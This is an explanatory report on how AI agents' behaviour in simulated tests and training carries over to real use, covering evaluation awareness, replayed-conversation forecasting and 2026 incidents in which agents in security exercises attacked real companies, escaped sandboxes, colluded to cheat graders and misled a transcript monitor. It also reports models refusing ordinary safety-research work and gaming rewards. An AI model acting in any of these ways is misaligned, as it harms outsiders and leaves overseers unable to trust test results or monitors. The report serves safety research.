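The results on Claw-Eval, real web search and office tasks are good evidence that agents can learn useful skills from simulated replies, and Agent World Model's results are good evidence that they can learn them from generated programs. But neither Zuo and colleagues, nor Li, Inan and colleagues, nor Zhou and colleagues reported harmful or irreversible actions separately from task success. If an agent improved from 65 to 70 successes in 100 tasks while the number of tasks in which it deleted something important rose from one to three, the success rate would show only the improvement.

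The closest evidence comes from tests of whether an agent knows when not to use a tool. Training in Agent World Model lowered one agent's score on these tests. Zuo and colleagues instead trained the agent itself to predict the software's replies, and its score on a newer version of the tests rose from 82.3 to 84.4. Its predictions of an action's result during terminal tasks were right 78.3 percent of the time, up from 69.9. An agent needs such predictions to avoid damage, but they don't ensure that it will choose the safer action.

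When an agent trains in software simulated by a language model, its caution may carry over to the real software less well than its skill. Liu, Hui and colleagues found that models regularly left out the side effects of an action, and much of the harm an agent can do is a side effect. Suppose that in the real software, deleting a customer's account also deletes the invoices the shop needs for its taxes. If the simulator removes the account but keeps the invoices, the agent learns that the deletion was safe, and a checklist that covers only the account's removal will reward the deletion.

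Researchers could test this by giving agents tasks in working copies of real software, containing things the agents could damage, before and after training them with a simulator. They would count the harmful actions each time and compare the results with those of agents trained in the working copies from the start. Because a working copy stores every change, the count could include damage that would not have appeared in the agent's or the simulator's output.

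## Does safe behaviour in a simulated test predict safe behaviour in use?

Simulated tests based on real conversations can predict roughly how often a language model will misbehave in everyday use. They provide much weaker evidence about rare, high-stakes situations. Prediction is difficult partly because a language model can often detect that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. A helicopter policy can exploit errors in its simulator, but it does not detect that it is in a simulation.

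### Tests that a language model writes

A safety test has to give an agent chances to do harm, preferably without access to real accounts. ToolEmu, introduced in 2023, uses a language model to simulate the agent's tools, so the agent can try to delete files or send payments without affecting real files or money.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has a language model invent the whole situation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes the procedure. A tester gives a model called the auditor a "seed instruction" that specifies the type of test. For example, the instruction might be to find out whether an agent that handles refunds will hide its mistakes. The auditor writes the agent's instructions, defines its tools, plays the customers and makes up every reply from the shop's database. If the agent refuses or becomes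 suspicious, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript.

Researchers first used Petri to find harmful behaviour, and later also to measure how often it occurs, according to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026). The measured rate is a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because many of Petri's scenarios are designed to provoke a failure.

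### Suspecting a test and suspecting a simulation

A model has evaluation awareness when it recognizes or suspects that someone is testing it. It has simulation awareness when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that its surroundings are simulated. A model that recognizes a well-known benchmark while working on real code may have only evaluation awareness. *Trilemma* (2026) labels the two separately, and found that agents with only simulation awareness had mostly noticed that the clock moved forward each time they used a tool.

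An agent that thinks its safety is being scored may be more careful than usual, while one that thinks nothing around it is real may be less careful. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suspected that the model's awareness of being in a simulation contributed to some of the unauthorized actions described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026).

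A model's behaviour also varies with the kind of test it infers. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities than when it wrote that the user was testing its limits.

Small flaws can reveal to an agent that it is in a simulation. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents responsible for a simulated crew. On its first watch, one agent found every equipment reading at zero and reported that the simulation "has not ticked". The researchers then ran the simulated equipment for 24 hours before each test and made the clock advance slightly with every tool call. After these and other corrections, words such as "simulation" appeared in only three reports across 672 episodes, and no agent claimed in those reports to be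 in a simulation. The researchers acknowledged that the corrections had changed what the agents wrote, but that they could not be sure the agents believed the habitat was real.

Awareness is spoken, or "verbalized", if it appears in the model's written reasoning or answer. Testers can count spoken awareness by searching transcripts, but unspoken awareness is much harder to detect.

### Real coding sessions and simulated copies

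AISI has tested how closely a simulation can match real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) adapted Petri to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They studied the requests the real program sends and gave the simulated version similar tools. They then took records of real Claude Code sessions at AISI, had a language model summarize each task, and ran the same tasks in the simulation.

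The researchers showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which was more likely to be a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time.

Models identified the simulation as a test more often when the tasks were more sensitive. In these tasks, the agent worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research, such as work on making models less inclined to preserve themselves. Models frequently mentioned the high stakes as a reason for thinking they were being tested.

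Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, such as an implausible tool reply, from awareness that comes from the task. Better simulation can reduce the first kind but can't do much about the second, because a model may reasonably doubt that anyone would give it such sensitive work. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. If companies routinely gave models this work, the same suspicions would arise in real use, and the tests would again be representative.

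The researchers confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models tested. But the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 percent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 percent. A model that would sabotage research only when sure it would not be caught could have passed.

Petri's ability to rewind a conversation can also hide the agent's awareness that it is being tested. If the agent writes that it is in a test, the auditor may rewind and retry until the agent stops writing it. The final version of the conversation then doesn't mention a test, though the agent may still suspect one. The researchers therefore also reported averages over all versions of each conversation.

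One behaviour, refusing to help with safety research, appeared both in the tests and in real use. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused in the simulation. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice during the researchers' own work, once when asked to format descriptions of the test scenarios. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they confirm that the refusals were not just a product of the simulation.

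### Safer when suspicious

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether models that give safe answers in chat also act safely when they control a robot. Each of the eleven tasks combines an ordinary instruction with a hidden hazard. In one, the operator asks the robot to refrigerate anything that needs to stay cold, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for reagents. Each task has six versions, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. In all six, the model has the information it needs to spot the hazard.

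Six models acted unsafely in 14 percent of episodes in chat and 47 percent in the robot simulator. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate rose from 2 to 80 percent, and the rates of the other two models with publicly available weights also rose sharply. The three closed models showed no measurable increase. A chat test would therefore have greatly understated how often DeepSeek acts unsafely as a robot controller, even if the model had never suspected it was being tested. Alt did not use a physical robot, so the rates in real use could differ again.

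Alt also checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they had identified a possible test. DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes with such signs and 39 percent of those without. If identifying a possible test made DeepSeek act more safely, tests would underestimate how often it acts unsafely in real use.

However, this is only a correlation, and the type of task may explain much of it. Across the models with visible reasoning, suspicion appeared in 19 percent of episodes that required a single answer, but only 6 percent of those where the model controlled a robot step by step. DeepSeek was also least safe in the step-by-step episodes.

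To see how large this effect could be, suppose suspicion makes no difference to DeepSeek's behaviour. In its 440 single-answer episodes, it acts unsafely in 20 percent and suspects a test in 30 percent. In its 220 step-by-step episodes, it acts unsafely in 70 percent and suspects a test in 10 percent. It would then be unsafe in 27 percent of all the episodes where it suspects a test and 40 percent of those where it doesn't, which is close to the gap that Alt found.

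A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also lead it to cause harm. In one episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse. It then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured bleach into hydrochloric acid, which releases chlorine gas.

### Changing the suspicion to see what happens

To find out whether awareness of being tested causes safer behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and keep everything else the same. One method, called steering, strengthens or weakens a pattern in a model's internal activity while it runs. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*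 (2025) found that steering changed how often models complied with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

A drop in refusals after steering does not prove that the model had refused because it recognised a test. The pattern for "this is a test" may overlap with the pattern for "refuse this request", so weakening the first could reduce refusals directly.

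Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate models' mentions of a test from their refusals. They ranked the neurons of several models by how much each neuron's activity differed between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the reasoning. They then held the top 5,000 at their average level for the other sentences. Before this change, the models mentioned a test in 12.6 to 51.8 percent of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterwards, they did so in at most 1.4 percent.

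One of the models, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests, even in attempts where it had not mentioned a test. The researchers estimate that the change in how often it mentioned tests accounted for only 4 to 10 percent of the fall in refusals. When they repeated the experiment but preserved the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned, while mentions of tests stayed rare. So roughly half of the original fall came from weakening refusal directly.

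Other researchers have edited the models' written reasoning instead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had little or no effect on open models' answers. Awareness of being tested can evidently change behaviour, but no single correction would make test results predict behaviour in use for every model.

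### Recognition without words

Counting only unprompted mentions of a test can make a new model seem less aware of being tested than its predecessor, even when it recognizes tests more often. Donnelly and colleagues report AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked after a session, Opus 4.6 recognized tests in 45.5 percent of cases, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

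Discarding the episodes in which a model mentions a test may achieve very little, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. Suppose an agent recognizes 900 of 1,000 tests, says so in 200 of them, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes one. In the 100 tests it doesn't recognize, it acts unsafely five times. Its measured rate of unsafe behaviour is 0.5 percent. Discarding those 200 episodes raises the rate only to 0.6 percent, but in real use, where the agent suspects nothing, the rate would be 5 percent.

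Anthropic has tried to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so, by training a second model to translate the first model's internal activity into sentences. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. Opus refused on ethical grounds and never mentioned a test, but the translation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the method found signs of recognition in more than 5 percent of cases. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports such signs in 26 percent of transcripts from the coding benchmark SWE-bench and under 1 percent of real conversations.

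Such methods are hard to check because nobody knows for certain which tests a model recognized. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognized a test, and not to mention being tested in its reasoning. With no special instructions, the model added the sign to 90.8 percent of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and to 7.7 percent of its answers in ordinary conversations.

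The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity, using ten simple classifiers known as linear probes and two newer types of method. None was reliably better than chance. The researchers did not test Anthropic's translation method. Earlier successes with probes may have a simpler explanation, because *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes mostly responded to the standard layout of benchmark questions.

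Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, showed that a model can still behave differently in tests after mentions of the test are removed from its reasoning. They used models trained to write a type of code annotation more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detected mention of a test from one model's reasoning, it still used the annotation 7 percentage points more often in tests. In another model, the gap was 65 points. Because the researchers had trained this difference into the models, the results show that it can persist but not how common it is.

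### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Testers can avoid many of the clues in invented scenarios by starting from real scenarios. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does this with public coding sessions. OpenAI has used the idea on a much larger scale to forecast how new models will behave after release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). Its method resembles Waymo's replays of recorded trips with new driving software.

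To forecast how often a new model will misbehave in use, OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and removes identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit then searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A grading model counts how often each known kind occurs, and that rate is the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, it applies the same grader to real conversations and compares the measured rates with the forecasts.

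The replayed conversations looked more like real conversations than like traditional tests to GPT-5.2. When asked to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of those from real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. They fixed their main forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before they looked at the real results. Their forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

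They first tested whether the replays could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared the replays with an older test made of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. In 13 cases, both methods made a prediction and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays got the direction right in 12 of them (92 percent) and the older test in 7 (54 percent). Three of the older test's six misses were ties, because it had found no extremist content from any of the models. Without those three cases, the scores would be nine and seven out of ten.

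On average over 20 categories, the replays' forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each behaviour would be as common in the new model as in the old one. The table gives five examples, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
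| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Many rates were similar for the two models, so assuming no change often worked well. The replays were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. They correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple, the kind of warning a developer most needs before release. They also predicted that harassment would fall by a third, but it rose slightly.

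### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

There were two possible sources of error. Users might have brought different conversations to GPT-5.4 than to GPT-5.2, or the simulated setting might have differed from the real product. To separate them, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release in the simulator. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ be its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, $r_{\text{new}}$ its simulated rate on its own conversations, and $r_{\text{real}}$ its rate in real use. Then

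$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{real}}} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{real}}}.$$

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using older conversations, since both its terms use the same model and simulator. The second measures the effect of the simulated setting, since both its terms use the same model and source of conversations. If the setting had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the setting must therefore account for a factor of at least eight.

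Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the real product's, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a reply may depend on a web page or file that has changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Calculator hacking involves a tool, so small differences in the setting could suppress it.

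The method would still have revealed calculator hacking before it first reached users. GPT-5.1 was the first model to show the behaviour, which stood out when the researchers later audited replayed conversations with that model.

The researchers also tried the method on coding agents, using about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. As in ToolEmu, a language model wrote the tools' replies. The researchers gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. They then used another model to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

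Outside researchers can do something similar with public data, though less accurately. The team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. In 63.9 percent of comparisons between two models, it correctly predicted which would misbehave more. Its forecast rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used OpenAI's recent conversations.

### Common mistakes and rare disasters

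Replayed conversations are good evidence about frequent behaviour when people keep using a model in much the same way. A developer can forecast how often a behaviour will occur, release the model and check the forecast. Even so, the forecast may be wrong by a factor of two or more, so it can't show that a rate is just below a strict limit.

Rare failures, like rare crashes, may never appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, but even with that many they could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies. Importance sampling could help, but only if testers had a good idea of which conversations are dangerous.

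The method also replays only one reply at a time, so it can miss harm that develops over a longer exchange. As in shadow mode, nobody finds out how the user would have responded.

Old conversations are least useful for testing when an agent gets new powers. Suppose an online shop's agent has only answered questions, and the shop now wants to let it make payments. The shop can replay past conversations to estimate how often the agent will misstate the returns policy, but none of them shows how it behaves with access to a bank account. Testers have to invent those scenarios, and the agent may recognize most of them as tests because the tasks are unusual and high-stakes, however realistic the tools are. Finding no fraud in 500 invented scenarios is therefore weak evidence that the agent would never commit it.

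## What happens when an agent in a simulated exercise can reach real systems?

Agents that can reach real systems from a simulated exercise sometimes attack them. In 2026 this happened during security tests by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI. Some agents treated real companies and people as part of the simulation, while others recognized that their targets were real and attacked anyway. Better isolation would have prevented most of the harm, but later experiments suggest that the agents' training contributed too.

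### Exercises that reached outsiders

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that the company found by searching about 141,000 test runs. It later found a fourth. All of them began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic was testing the models rather than training them. It had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that they did. The instructions also didn't limit where the models could look for the hidden text.

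| Model | Whom it attacked | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | An unrelated third party | Collected passwords, changed settings and read one person's details |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user data and deleted an account |
| Internal research model | An unrelated company | Downloaded files, then stopped when it recognized the company as real |
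| Claude Mythos 5 | Users of a public software library | Published malicious code that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database |

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

AISI was also running tests, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access to measure the most they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agents' instructions did not forbid using the internet this way. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise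 appear to have no permitted solution, but agents sometimes attacked outsiders even with the correct instructions.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May and June, agents in training found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had enabled neither in many of their environments. In July, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, where each agent has to exploit a weakness in a given program. The agents again got past their restrictions, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

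Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the July attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat. Many had already worked out the answers to their tasks but believed the grader would check how they got them, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about the grader. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

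An earlier case occurred in training. Researchers at Alibaba report in *Let It Flow* (2025) that during reinforcement learning, their agent ROME opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Its prompts had asked for neither. The harm they describe was to the company itself, mainly wasted computing and higher costs.

### Mistaking reality for a simulation

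The sim-to-real gap usually arises because a simulator is wrong about reality. But even with a perfect simulator, an agent can mistake reality for a simulation. In a simulated shop, an agent can send a fictional customer $10,000 to check that the payment tool works. If it does the same in a real shop because it thinks the customer is fictional, the shop loses $10,000. More realistic simulators can make this mistake more likely, because the agent can no longer rely on realistic details to tell that something is real.

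An agent that is unsure whether its target is real can avoid attacking a real one by holding back. Anthropic's researchers paused a replay of the Mythos 5 incident and asked the model how likely it was that the target was real. It answered 5 percent, then lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 percent at most when they asked why it was continuing. An agent that accepted a 5 percent risk 1,000 times would attack about 50 real targets if its estimates were accurate.

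Anthropic initially said in July that the models had attacked real systems because they falsely believed everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It called this belief arguably reasonable, since it had told them they had no internet access. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make the models behave as intended). Even then, it thought Mythos 5 had gone to unacceptable lengths.

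In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two faults in the models themselves. By September, the company was calling them biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. The company also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

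### The experiments behind the new explanation

Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so for only about 1 percent of its actions.

This comparison alone does not prove bias, because the copies lacked the statement that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason for doubt. But enough evidence should eventually outweigh such a statement. Suppose an agent starts out 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation, and then makes ten independent observations, each three times as likely in reality as in a simulation. The odds that its surroundings are real become

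$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 3^{10} \approx 596,$$

which is a probability of 99.8 percent. If the agent explains away each observation as a realistic touch, it stays at 1 percent however many it makes. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

The researchers then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, this time with stronger evidence that its surroundings were real. It acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent, much the same as before. It stopped using its original route only when told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of runs.

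Mythos 5 also tended to continue whatever it was already doing. It stopped 90 percent of the time when it had just been reminded which systems were in scope, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

The internal research model had stopped on its own, which Anthropic first saw as encouraging. When the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5 percent of the time. If every ten turns carried the same independent chance, it would stop within 100 turns about 43 percent of the time. The chance would be lower if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing.

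Mistaking reality for a simulation does not explain every incident. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. In reruns, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the share in which Opus 4.7 interacted with the company's system from 69 to 23 percent. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but it assumed the machines it attacked belonged to the exercise. It had tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task did not work.

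### What AISI found about Mythos 5

AISI investigated its own incident, sharing findings with Anthropic but running separate experiments. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the summary of its progress that Mythos 5 wrote just before submitting the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated replies from its tools, or asked it about the situation.

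After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people, though this mismatch depended partly on the wording of the question.

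The researchers also examined the model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers also keep such files. In 12 percent, it cited dates in 2026, although it really was 2026. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so this pattern is good evidence of bias. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that allowed the model to finish its task, but they didn't have enough information about its training to test this.

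### Recreating the incidents in simulation

AISI then built 100 simulated security exercises in which an agent could attack people outside its task. Anthropic built two tests. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise was outside the permitted scope. In the other, the agent could not finish an ordinary computing task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model misbehaved.

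| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: severely harmful action | Anthropic: tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | 82 | 59 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | 39 | 35 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | 33 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | not reported | not reported |

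Anthropic's figures for harmful actions are higher partly because they include steps such as faking an identity, and because the model running the test tried to provoke misbehaviour.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack would be impractical, while Opus 5.5 held back mainly because an attack would be harmful or out of scope. OpenAI's later, more capable models attacked more often.

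Even so, AISI can't be confident that Anthropic's newer models have improved as much as their scores suggest. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. The newer models suspected this much more often, which generally led them not to attack. Opus 5.5's score of zero may therefore partly reflect this suspicion, and it might still attack in a real exercise that it took for a test of its hacking skill.

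Recognizing a simulation can also make a model behave worse than it would in reality. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools' replies were fabricated, so its rate of 32 percent may overstate what it would do to real people. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag test, every model that took a severely harmful action had first treated its surroundings, or at least the people in them, as fake. The models were right, but Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way when its targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers still count harmful behaviour as important evidence when a model believes it is in a simulation.

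Anthropic also tested newer models by replaying the moments when its earlier models had begun or committed to their attacks. Mythos 5.1 held back in about 75 to 85 percent of replays. Opus 5 always held back in replays of the Mythos 5 incident, but almost never in replays of the incident involving the internal research model. These results suggest a real but uneven improvement, although the replays tested only the next turn.

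### Did training reward the wrong methods?

OpenAI found direct evidence that training had rewarded agents for going out of bounds. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. OpenAI reports that the agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to set an exact time for a social-media post, but the page had no option for this. It took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time and was also rewarded. Out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

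Impossible tasks encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An agent that can't solve a task legitimately can earn a reward only by cheating, unless the grader also rewards it for stopping.

Anthropic tested the effect of such rewards by training a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 environments where cheating was possible. This model attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did. This is strong evidence that rewarding cheating can make an agent more likely to attack outsiders. But Anthropic chose the flawed environments deliberately, so the experiment does not show how much a few overlooked flaws contributed to the real incidents.

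### Isolation failures or bad habits from training?

Anthropic thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The same is probably true of AISI's incident, since the agents needed the internet to reach their targets. Neither set of exercises was closed off from real systems, so the agents' mistakes could not be assumed harmless, as mistakes in a simulation usually are.

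The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it can be to isolate a simulation from real systems. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents found weaknesses that nobody knew about. Developers can test the isolation of a helicopter simulation once and rely on it, because the helicopter's control policy does not search for ways out. One test may not be enough for a capable software agent, which might search for them, especially if training has rewarded it for doing so.

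It is less clear whether practising in simulations teaches agents to ignore real consequences. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. In one episode, it paid with a colleague's credit card because it was in "a sandbox anyway". Anthropic suggests that its models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulated.

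However, this behaviour became less common over the course of Mythos 5's training, so the rewards were apparently not strengthening it overall. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also did not need to believe they were in a simulation. Wijk and colleagues found that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help their fellow agents cheat. Opus 4.7 also knew that its target was real. Rewards for finishing a task by any available means explain more of the cases than simulation alone. None of these investigations compared agents trained in simulations with agents trained on real systems, which would be the most direct way to separate the two causes.

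Training can also reduce the problem. Anthropic had early versions of environments that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, but left them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake. Anthropic later took a version of the model from halfway through training and trained it with a wider set of these environments. That version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

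Some remedies are simple. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every test that the sandbox is closed, and to check that the task can be solved. Testers should also tell the agent not to use the internet, rather than that there is none, because an instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to be open. The agent also needs a way to stop. When researchers gave the internal research model a command for ending an impossible task, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target.

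Monitoring can catch an agent that still reaches real systems, but the agent's biased reasoning can also mislead the monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Isolation also protects people only while it lasts. An online shop can train its refund agent in a closed simulation, but the agent eventually has to work with real customers' accounts. If it has learned to treat uncertain situations as simulated, it may then do the most harm through the access its job requires.
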